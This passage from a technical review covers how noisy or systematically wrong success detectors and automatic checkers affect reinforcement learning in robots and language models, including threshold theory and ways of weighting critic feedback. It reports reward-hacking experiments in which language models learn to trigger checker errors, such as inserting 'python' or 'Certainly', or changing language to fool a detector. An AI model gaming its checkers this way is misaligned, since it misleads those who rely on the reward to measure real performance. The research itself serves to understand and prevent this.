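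A detector can have high accuracy even if it labels nearly every attempt a failure. In one part of the benchmark, a specialised detector called RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures correctly, but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test set were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well.

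The latest general-purpose models are much better in some settings. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) tested several of them alongside a detector he had trained on robot videos. The first test used the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, and the second used recordings from eight other combinations of laboratory, robot and camera.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 | Balanced accuracy, other setups |
|---|---|---|
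| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

RoboJev's training data included other recordings from the SO-101 setup, so some drop on the second set of videos was to be expected. But the general-purpose models, which Chen did not train on either setup, dropped just as much, so the second set may be harder to judge. Either way, an error rate measured in one laboratory is a poor guide to the error rate in another. Small differences between the detectors mean little, because the general-purpose models were given four frames per attempt and RoboJev at least ten.

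Some videos don't show the outcome. Chen had one person label 200 clips from public datasets, and the labeller marked 65 of them as unclear. Chen points out that nobody can confirm success or failure if the object is out of view or the video ends too soon. RoboJev still returns a probability of success for every clip, and a fixed cut-off turns that into a verdict. As with the cup camera, missing evidence still produces a verdict, but here the error may go the other way. The cup camera treats missing evidence as "wrong", whereas Navasardyan and colleagues found that ambiguous evidence tended to produce a verdict of success. In the written reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, they often found doubts about the outcome followed by the answer "success", but they read only a small share of its errors and followed no fixed procedure.

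### What detector errors do to training

Real robots learn less from automatic scores than from human ones. *RoboReward* trained a robot arm on two tasks with three sources of reward and tested each result in 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

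RoboReward 8B had also been more accurate than Gemini on a separate set of scored videos, with an average error of 0.67 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.91 for Gemini. A fairly small difference in average error therefore coincided with a large difference in what the robot learned.

The kind of error also matters. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used a smaller version of RoboReward to decide when a robot had succeeded and could end the episode. It detected 51 successes, but 45 were false, often because the robot had picked up the wrong object. Their own model, Robometer, detected 18 successes, all of them real. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

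In a two-stage task, the robot had to put corn in a pot before starting the next step. It often dropped the corn beside the pot, but RoboReward often gave this a full score and let the robot continue. The robot's success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward, while training with Robometer raised it to 70%.

Robometer's clean record did not carry over to another task. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. Robometer's success test passed 73% of the attempts that opened the correct drawer, but also 89% of those that opened the wrong one. After training in simulation on Robometer's scores, a physical robot opened the correct drawer in 17.5% of trials, up from 10.8%, but it also opened the wrong drawer in 24.2%, up from 8.3%. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

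### Comparing sensors to find a fault

A second camera lets the program check each reading. If the two cameras place the cup in different squares, at least one is wrong, and the program can withhold feedback. Suppose each camera gives a false position 10% of the time, independently of the other. Exactly one will be wrong in 18% of steps and both in 1%, so comparing them reveals at least 18 of every 19 steps with a false position. The comparison doesn't show which camera is wrong, so engineers often add a third and look for the one that disagrees with the other two.

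This calculation depends on the cameras failing independently. Two cameras mounted side by side will lose the cup behind the same arm, and a change in the lighting may affect both. A camera on the opposite side of the table or a different kind of sensor would be more useful.

The software also has to compare the camera views. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a robot that failed to pick up some grapes. The grapes appeared to be between the gripper's fingers in one view, but the other two showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B-it received all three views and output "success".

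A robot with one camera has no second reading to check the first against. If its software places a cup on the left, the robot cannot determine from that reading alone whether the cup is there or the camera has tilted. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues note that existing methods for detecting unreliable sensors need several sensors, which robots deployed in public may not have.

The robot can still check whether successive readings make sense. An image that never changes suggests a stuck camera, and a cup that jumps across the table between two frames suggests a false detection. If the robot knows exactly where the camera is, it can also use its joint angles to predict when its arm will block the view. These checks can miss slow drift, or a bowl that the software mistakes for the cup in every frame, because both produce a smooth series of believable positions. Closing the gripper can also show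 whether the cup was there, but only once the robot has tried to grasp it.

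## When does wrong feedback slow learning, and when does it teach the wrong behaviour?

A robot that cannot check its sensor may still learn its task, because some errors cancel out over many attempts. Other errors accumulate until the robot learns to choose a worse action. Which of these happens depends mainly on whether the errors favour some actions over others, and much less on how many there are.

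### Random errors and their cost in data

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 when a camera detects success and 0 when it detects failure. As before, $e_+$ is the false negative rate and $e_-$ is the false positive rate. If the errors are random, each rate is the same for every action.

An action that truly succeeds with probability $p$ then has an expected observed reward of

$$p(1-e_+) + (1-p)\,e_- = e_- + (1-e_+-e_-)\,p$$

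The first term, $e_-$, raises every action's average equally, so it does not affect which one looks best. The factor $1-e_+-e_-$, often written $J$, shrinks the differences between actions. While $e_+ + e_-$ is below 1, the better action still has the higher average. When the sum is exactly 1, all actions have the same average. When it is above 1, the order reverses and the robot learns to prefer the worst action.

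For example, a robot might grasp a cup from the side, which works 90% of the time, or from above, which works 60% of the time. If it tries both equally often, a camera with $e_+ = 0.3$ and $e_- = 0.1$ is wrong 25% of the time. The observed average is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 for the side grasp and 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.46 for the grasp from above, so the side grasp still looks better.

The errors shrink the difference between the two averages from 0.30 to 0.18, so the robot needs more attempts to detect it. It has to repeat both grasps until chance fluctuations in the averages are small compared with this difference. These fluctuations shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tries, so a difference 0.6 times as large takes about 2.8 times as many tries (1/0.6²). In general, the data needed grows roughly as $1/(1-e_+-e_-)^2$. Wang and colleagues proved an upper bound of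 this form for a type of Q-learning that knows the error rates and corrects each reward for them.

The rule is only approximate, because camera errors also change how much the rewards fluctuate. In this example, they bring both averages closer to one half, where rewards of 0 and 1 vary most. For the average rewards to differ by two standard errors, the robot needs about 59 tries of each grasp, about four times the 15 it would need if the camera made no errors.

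All this assumes that the robot averages over its tries, but the learner in the cup task did not. Its learning rate was 1.0, so each new result replaced the old entry. A single random error could have taught it the wrong behaviour. If the gripper had failed to register the first successful grasp, the robot would have recorded −10, and its exploration temperature was so low that it would almost never have grasped over that square again. When the reward is unreliable, a robot needs a lower learning rate and enough exploration to retry actions that once seemed bad.

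### When errors favour one action

Now suppose the camera's only error is to record 40% of the successful side grasps as failures because the arm hides them. The side grasp then has an observed average of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, while the grasp from above keeps its true average of 0.60. The grasp from above looks better even though it is worse and only 18% of the camera's verdicts are wrong.

More data makes this mistake more likely. The table gives the approximate probability that the side grasp, which is actually better, has the higher observed average.

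| Tries of each grasp | No errors | Random errors (25% wrong) | Occlusion (18% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 79% | 39% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 20% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

The camera's overall $J$ would not reveal the problem. The occluded camera misses 24% of all successes and reports no false ones, so its $J$ is 0.76, higher than the 0.6 of the camera with random errors. The derivation no longer applies because it requires both grasps to have the same error rates.

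Some systematic errors are harmless. The ranking flips only if the arm hides more than a third of the successful side grasps. If the arm hid successful top-down grasps instead, the side grasp would look even better than it is.

The camera's error rate also falls as the robot learns. Once the robot starts to prefer the grasp from above, it makes fewer side grasps, so the camera makes fewer mistakes. An engineer monitoring the camera's accuracy would see it approach 100% while the robot settled on the worse grasp.

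### When it pays to delay finishing

Even random errors can teach the wrong behaviour if the length of the task depends on what the robot does. The false positive rate adds the same amount to every reward, so a robot that takes longer collects more of this extra reward. The addition is harmless only if every policy collects the same number of rewards.

Suppose the camera scores every step, and the episode ends when the robot completes the task. Completing it now has an expected reward of $1-e_+$. Waiting one more step earns $e_-$ on average, but multiplies the final reward by the discount factor $\gamma$. Delay therefore pays if

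$$e_- > (1-\gamma)(1-e_+)$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and no false negatives, any false positive rate above 1% makes never finishing the task more rewarding than finishing it immediately. At 2%, although $J$ is still 0.98, a robot that never finishes a 200-step episode collects about four false rewards before discounting, compared with at most one true reward for finishing immediately. A penalty for each step, like the −1 in the cup task, reduces the advantage of not finishing. So does ending the episode at the first reported success, although a false reward may then end it before the robot has done the task.

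Learned rewards can cause the same problem without any sensor fault. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied robots that imitate an expert. The reward comes from a program trained to tell the expert's actions from the robot's, and one common version of this reward is never negative. In their example, the expert reaches a goal in two steps, which earn rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48. Stepping back from the second position to the first earns close to nothing, but lets the robot collect the 0.30 again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot therefore earns more by looping once before reaching the goal (1.06) than by going there directly (0.77).

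*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested this kind of reward in several simulated environments. Learners with always-positive rewards failed in all of them and ran every episode to the time limit. Where there were several ways to end an episode, learners with always-negative rewards ended it sooner but completed the task less often.

### A threshold for random errors

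Controlled tests of these predictions are easier with language models than with robots. Researchers often train language models with an automatic checker, a program that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A checker for mathematics compares the model's final answer with an answer key, and one for programming runs the model's code on a set of tests. To study wrong feedback, researchers start with an accurate checker and deliberately introduce errors into its rewards during training. They then use the original checker to measure what the model has learned.

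Most of these studies train models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a close relative. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Because the method compares answers only with each other, adding a constant to every reward has no effect. That leaves only the factor $J$ from the expected-reward formula.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how random errors affect this process. In the simplest version of their model, the probability $b$ of a bad answer changes during training according to

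$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(b)$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. Bad answers die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below zero. The paper's title refers to the prediction that, when $J$ is above zero, errors change the rate of learning but not its final result.

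According to this equation, halving $J$ roughly doubles the training time, whereas the earlier $1/J^2$ rule gives four times as much data. The equation gives a smaller increase because it describes the average over many answers and leaves out chance fluctuations.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 programming problems. They ran each setting five times and measured the share of new problems the model solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

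| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results support the threshold at zero. Training stopped after two passes through the problems, when all the noisy runs were still behind, so the results don't show whether models trained with a noisy checker eventually catch up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

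### Errors that a model learns to trigger

The threshold applies to a checker that is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of error with systematic errors that a model can learn to trigger or avoid. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each model trained for 500 steps, with 256 answers per step, and then answered 500 new questions.

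| Errors in the checker | Correct answers, Qwen | Correct answers, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
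| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. One is a delay, in which the model learns more slowly but ends up close to where it would have been with a perfect checker. Random errors usually had this effect, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half its correct answers. Rejecting answers with a particular symbol also caused only a delay, because the models learned to stop using the symbol.

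In a plateau, the model improves but stops too early. This happened when the checker accepted numbers that were nearly right. The models learned to get close, and by about step 50 the false positive rate had risen to almost 100%. From then on, nearly every answer received the same reward, so no answer was above average and the models had little left to learn from.

In a collapse, the model loses abilities it already had. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models began to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, instead of working out the sum. When the accepted word was "Certainly", they just opened with it and mostly continued to reason correctly, so training reached a plateau.

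To find out why some words are so much more harmful, the researchers trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it and whether answers containing it were better or worse than other answers to the same question. They call the second measure conditional advantage. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase that the checker always accepts | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final share of correct answers |
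|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases associated with good answers led to a plateau. Common phrases associated with bad answers caused a collapse, because the model received many rewards for bad answers from the start. Rare ones disappeared before they could do much harm, because genuine rewards made other answers more common. The model trained with "reason step by" ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. Each phrase had only one training run, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single result.

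The error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses the checker accepted by keeping only those on one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial false positive rate but worsened the results, especially for OLMo, perhaps because the checker now rewarded the model for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

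In another test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so its false negative rate began close to 100% and $J$ was close to zero. The models still learned, but after a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

A trigger also has to work reliably. When the word "python" triggered a false reward only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the model did not exploit the word, and training was almost normal.

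Using a perfect checker at some steps helped but did not remove the triggers. When it was used at one step in ten, learning that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These results held across three random seeds and in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model. Another model, already trained to follow instructions, was unaffected by the "python" error because it never wrote the word. The harm from a faulty checker therefore depends partly on what the learner already tends to do.

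### Can more computing power make up for errors?

If errors only slow learning, a longer or larger training run should make up for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested this in a 2026 paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school-level word problems, with 8, 16 or 32 answers per question, and varied the false positive and false negative rates from 0 to 50% each.

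More answers per question improved accuracy at every error rate, but models with a noisy checker remained less accurate than those with an accurate checker and the same computing power. According to a formula fitted to the larger model's results, doubling the number of answers adds about 3.4 percentage points of accuracy, while raising both error rates from zero to 40% removes about 18. Making up for that loss would take five doublings, or more than 30 times as many answers, if the trend continued that far.

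A noisy checker with more computing power could still be more useful than an accurate one with very little. In additional tests, the larger model did better with 64 answers per question and 30% errors of both kinds than with 4 answers per question and no errors.

This study and the theory of Rad and colleagues address different questions, although their results seem to contradict each other. The theory describes what happens if training continues indefinitely, while Mitsuhashi and colleagues trained for one pass through the problems and varied the number of answers instead. They chose one pass because the observed reward had stopped rising well before the end.

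They also used a KL penalty, a common safeguard that discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues left it out of their experiments but included it in part of their theory. With the penalty, training settles where the pull of the rewards balances the pull back towards the original model. Errors weaken the rewards but not the penalty, so a noisy checker leads to a permanently worse result. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) independently reaches the same conclusion. For this setup, the theory therefore predicts a gap that persists after long training.

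The titles of two other studies also seem to contradict each other. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that a model learning to program came within about one percentage point of its normal score when up to 20% of verdicts were wrong, and within two points at 30%, though the uncertainty in these results allows for somewhat larger losses. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that training on incorrect answer keys lowered mathematics scores by 8–10%.

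The kind of error explains much of the difference. Plesner and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, choosing afresh each time a problem came up, so the errors could average out. A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time, like a camera that always misreads the same square. Zhu and Kang also showed that earlier reports of successful training on entirely wrong answers were mistaken, because some of the supposedly wrong answers were correct.

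*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and concludes that the structure of errors matters more than their frequency. But random errors can still do serious harm. In one study it describes, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were randomly reversed, although $J$ was 0.4. Systematic false positives also don't always lead to exploitation. In another study, incomplete programming tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points without worsening the model's real performance.

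The evidence covers a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

### False positives or false negatives?

In the expected-reward formula, false positives and false negatives have the same effect, since $J$ depends only on the sum of their rates. Experiments often show that one is worse, but not always the same one. In the programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, false positives did slightly more harm at the same $J$. Mitsuhashi and colleagues concluded that false negatives did more harm in their word problems. Their evidence is weak, because they ran each setting only once and their fitted formula predicts almost equal benefits from a moderate rate of either error alone. It is unlikely that both errors really help, so the formula probably does not describe low error rates well.

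In robot experiments, false positives have usually been worse than false negatives. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a simulated arm to reach a target while randomly reversing some of its rewards. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes were marked as failures, but its performance fell sharply as more failures were marked as successes.

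One likely reason is that a robot at the start of training almost always fails. Suppose one action succeeds 2% of the time and another 1%. A 10% false negative rate misses one in ten of these successes, while a 10% false positive rate adds about five to ten false successes for every real one. $J$ is 0.9 in both cases, and the difference between the two actions' average rewards shrinks by the same amount, but false positives make the observed rewards vary much more. To tell the two actions apart, the robot needs about 1.1 times as much data as with a perfect sensor when the errors are false negatives, and about 8.4 times as much when they are false positives.

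By the same reasoning, false negatives should become more harmful once the learner usually succeeds. Rad and colleagues' equations also predict this late in training. This reasoning might explain why false positives did more harm in their difficult programming task, where the model initially solved only about one problem in eight. Egashira and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. With 50% random errors, false positives were worse for Qwen and false negatives were worse for OLMo, even though both models answered most questions correctly by the end.

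False positives can do further damage when a task has several stages. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divided simulated manipulation tasks into steps and used a vision-language model to decide when the robot had completed each one. Once the model judged a step complete, the robot began to receive rewards for the next. In such a system, a false positive moves the robot on to the next step before it has finished the current one.

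Repeated checks make a program more likely to move on before a step is finished. If it checks an unfinished step ten times, with an independent 30% chance of a false acceptance each time, it will wrongly move on in 97% of cases. A false rejection only delays a robot that has finished the step, because the next check will probably be correct.

False rejections are only this mild if the errors are independent. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) added errors to a success detector that told already trained robots when to move on to the next command. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false positives drastically reduced performance and false negatives had a moderate effect. According to the paper, real false negatives may do more damage, because a detector that misses a success once may keep missing it for many steps. This would happen if a camera's view were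 blocked.

### From language models to robots

The expected-reward formula applies to any learner with rewards of 0 and 1, so the distinction between random and systematic errors carries over to robots. However, robots may not tolerate random errors as well as language models do, because they have far fewer attempts to learn from. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, each model produced 128,000 answers over 500 training steps, while the robot in the cup task had 40 episodes. With the random errors in the grasping example, a robot would need about 59 tries of each grasp to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Errors that only delay a language model's learning could therefore make a robot's training fail completely.

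The language models in these studies could also solve some of the problems at the start, whereas a robot that starts from nothing has few true successes to outweigh the false ones. The GRPO experiments provide little evidence about the incentive to delay, because a language model typically receives one reward for a complete answer. GRPO removes any constant added to the rewards for a question, but Q-learning does not, so a robot that receives a reward at every step can still collect more reward by taking longer.

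Robots can learn to trigger false positives much as language models do. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, training on Robometer's scores made robots open the wrong drawer more often. But the robots also succeeded more often, unlike the language models that collapsed.

Before training, the robots opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%, and most of the remaining attempts achieved little. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. Correct and wrong drawer openings both scored highly, so training replaced the low-scoring attempts with more of both.

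Luo and colleagues turned this into a rule that an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Like conditional advantage, the rule compares a mistake with what the learner would otherwise do, but it uses the reward model's scores instead of the true ones. People can therefore apply it before training without a perfect checker, but they still have to identify the mistake in recordings of the untrained robot.

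They tested the rule on a second simulated task, in which a robot had to stack a particular cube on a block and ignore a decoy. They predicted that Robometer would encourage the robot to stack the decoy in only one of three arrangements of the objects. After training, the robot stacked the decoy in 69% of attempts in that arrangement, up from 20%. In the other two, training eliminated the mistake.

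## How does a robot weigh doubtful feedback, and what does a wrong weight cost?

The robots that learned to open the wrong drawer had no reward except Robometer's scores. A robot that also has a reliable reward can use a critic's feedback as hints about how to earn that reward. A trust setting, which the designer usually has to choose before training, controls how much the hints change the robot's behaviour. If the setting is too low, the robot wastes good feedback, and if it is too high, the robot learns the critic's mistakes.

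### Adding feedback to the reward

The simplest method is to add a bonus $b$ to the reward when the feedback is "right" and subtract $b$ when it is "wrong". Researchers call this reward shaping, and $b$ is the trust setting. The learning algorithm stays the same, but the robot now maximises a different reward, and the behaviour that earns the most may not be the best way to do the task.

Suppose the gripper is directly over the cup, and the camera judges moves but not grasps. The camera makes one systematic error, which is to return "right" when the gripper leaves this square for a neighbouring one. It also returns "right", correctly, when the gripper comes back. Each of these moves earns $b-1$. With a discount factor of 0.9, and leaving aside the 16-action limit, going back and forth forever is worth

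$$\frac{b-1}{1-0.9} = 10(b-1)$$

Grasping the cup earns a reward of 100, so any bonus above 11 teaches the robot to hover around the cup instead of picking it up. If the camera had correctly returned "wrong" for the outward move, the penalty would have cancelled the bonus and the loop would have earned nothing.

A learner can also get stuck in a loop when every bonus is given correctly. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a program that learns to ride a bicycle to a goal and receives an extra reward for staying balanced. It may learn to ride in circles, because turning towards the goal risks a fall, while circling keeps earning the balance reward.

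Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the robot for the change in potential when it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\text{bonus} = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

The robot gains the potential of each state on arrival and loses it on departure, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes the two amounts cancel exactly. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, every route from a starting state $s_0$ therefore collects the same total bonus, $-\phi(s_0)$, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any bonus without this form can change the best policy in some tasks.

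A critic's verdicts generally don't have this form, especially when some of them are wrong. Still, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee.

Evidence also suggests that people do not intend their feedback as reward. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports two experiments with a virtual animal. The results were more consistent with teachers using praise and blame to comment on actions than with teachers expecting the learner to maximise its praise.

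### Steering the choice of action

Feedback can influence what the robot does without changing what it is trying to maximise. Much of the work on this uses TAMER, a framework in which a program learns to predict the feedback a person would give. Its prediction for action $a$ in state $s$ is $\hat H(s,a)$. A TAMER robot simply takes the action with the highest prediction, while TAMER+RL combines the predictions with an ordinary reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways of doing this, and four of them worked well:

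| Method | How the predicted feedback enters |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The robot adds $\beta\hat H(s,a)$ to the reward |
| Q augmentation | The robot adds $\beta\hat H(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a)$, both when choosing an action and when updating its estimates |
| Action biasing | The robot adds $\beta\hat H(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a)$ only when choosing an action |
| Control sharing | With probability $\beta$, the robot takes the action with the highest $\hat H$; otherwise it makes its own choice |

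Here $\beta$ is the trust setting. Another variant turned the predictions into a potential, as the theorem requires, but had little effect. Knox and Stone suggest that people's feedback shows which action is better in a given state but contains little information about which states are better.

Knox and Stone's later paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), compared the four methods over a range of values of $\beta$. One task was to drive an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth, and the other was to balance a pole on a moving cart. Action biasing and control sharing did best on both. On the pole task, reward shaping made no significant difference even at its best setting. Methods performed better the more they acted on the choice of action and the less they interfered with the updates to $Q$.

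Suppose the robot's table entries are 79 for moving right, which is correct, and 70 for moving left. A mistaken teacher's predicted feedback is −1 for right and +1 for left. With action biasing and $\beta = 10$, the totals are 69 and 80, so the robot goes left. But the table still contains 79 and 70, so the robot will go right again once $\beta$ drops below 4.5. With reward shaping, the teacher's mistake would have changed the table entries.

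This protection only covers actions the robot has tried. If false feedback keeps it from ever moving right, the entry for that move stays at its starting value, and the robot has no correct value to return to. The example also shows that $\beta$ has to suit the scale of the rewards. A value of 10 would overwhelm the rewards in a task where the largest is 1, but would hardly matter in a task with rewards in the thousands.

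Control sharing avoids the problem of scale, but it does not adjust for the strength of the evidence. At $\beta = 0.8$, the robot follows the predicted feedback at least 80% of the time, even in a square where hundreds of attempts have shown that feedback to be wrong.

### Treating feedback as evidence

Policy Shaping, introduced by Griffith and colleagues, weights feedback by the critic's accuracy, $C$. Its algorithm, Advise, treats each verdict as a noisy label and calculates how likely the action is to be good, using only $C$ and the number of labels of each kind.

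Suppose an action has received $m$ "right" labels and $n$ "wrong" ones. If the errors are random and independent, and equally likely for good and bad actions, a good action would produce these labels with probability $C^m(1-C)^n$. For a bad action, the "right" labels are the errors, so the probability is $(1-C)^m C^n$. If the action was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

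$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^m(1-C)^n}{C^m(1-C)^n + (1-C)^m C^n}$$

Dividing every term by $C^n(1-C)^n$ leaves only the difference $\Delta = m - n$:

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

Thirteen "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones therefore count the same as three "right" labels alone. Equivalently, each "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is good by $C/(1-C)$, and each "wrong" label divides them by the same factor.

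| Assumed accuracy | Factor per label | P(good) at Δ = 1 | P(good) at Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 55% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 80% | 98% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 95% | 99.99% |

If the robot assumes a label has a 0.5 probability of being correct, the label has no effect. Below 0.5, a "right" label counts against the action, so a robot can learn from a critic that is usually wrong, provided it knows this.

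Usually the robot must choose between several actions. Griffith and colleagues assume that the critic has exactly one best action in mind for each state, and then the probability of each action being that one is proportional to $(C/(1-C))^{\Delta}$. They call the result the feedback policy, $\pi_F$. The robot also has a policy of its own, $\pi_R$, based on the reward. They obtained it with Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a range of plausible values for each entry in the table and estimates how likely each action is to have the highest value. Advise multiplies the two policies and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

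$$\pi(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a)\,\pi_F(s,a)$$

For example, suppose the robot's own experience gives a probability of 60% to moving left, 20% to moving right and 20% to everything else. The camera has labelled moving right "correct" once. With an assumed accuracy of 0.8, this label raises the weight on moving right from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves the other weights at 0.6 and 0.2, so the robot moves right with a probability of 50%. A second "correct" label raises this probability to 80%. With an assumed accuracy of 0.55, the first label would have raised the probability of moving right only from 20% to 23%.

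If the robot's own policy favours moving left by a thousand to one, it takes about five net "right" labels to bring moving right level, because each label multiplies the odds by four and 4⁵ is 1,024. The balance between feedback and experience therefore depends on how much evidence each provides. Multiplying the two is correct only if their errors are independent, and a robot that misreads its own position may corrupt both at once.

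### Testing Advise with inaccurate teachers

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three other methods in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The Pac-Man board was a five-by-five grid with two pellets and one ghost. In Frogger, the learner had to cross a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. The learner gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing, and lost 1 for each time step. A simulated teacher knew one best action in every state, and the researchers varied how often it gave feedback and how often that feedback was correct.

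The scores below compare the total reward over 300 episodes with that of a learner without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward. Zero means that feedback made no difference, and a negative score means that it made learning worse. (The printed table swaps the frequency and accuracy values for the two middle conditions. Those given here follow the text and figures.)

| Feedback | Game | Reward shaping | Action biasing | Control sharing | Advise |
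|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, 100% correct | Pac-Man | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| | Frogger | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.47 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.02 |
| 10% of actions, 100% correct | Pac-Man | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| | Frogger | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.17 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.13 |
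| | Frogger | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Advise never did noticeably worse than learning without a teacher, while each of the other methods did at least once. Feedback that was 55% correct did the most damage, particularly with control sharing. Reward shaping led to the loops described earlier. In Frogger, Griffith and colleagues had to reduce the shaping bonus from 100 to 1 to prevent loops, and in Pac-Man the character moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near.

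The comparison favours Advise because the researchers gave it the true accuracy of the feedback in every condition, while they tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings throughout. To see how much this mattered, they varied the size of the bonus in action biasing. Large bonuses of 500 and 1,000 worked well when 80% of the feedback was correct, but the best bonus was zero when only 55% was correct. In Pac-Man, a bonus of 1,000 improved learning at 80% accuracy and made it far worse at 55%. Action biasing therefore depends on the critic's accuracy as much as Advise does, but the best bonus also depends on the size of the rewards and the length of training.

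### When the assumed accuracy is wrong

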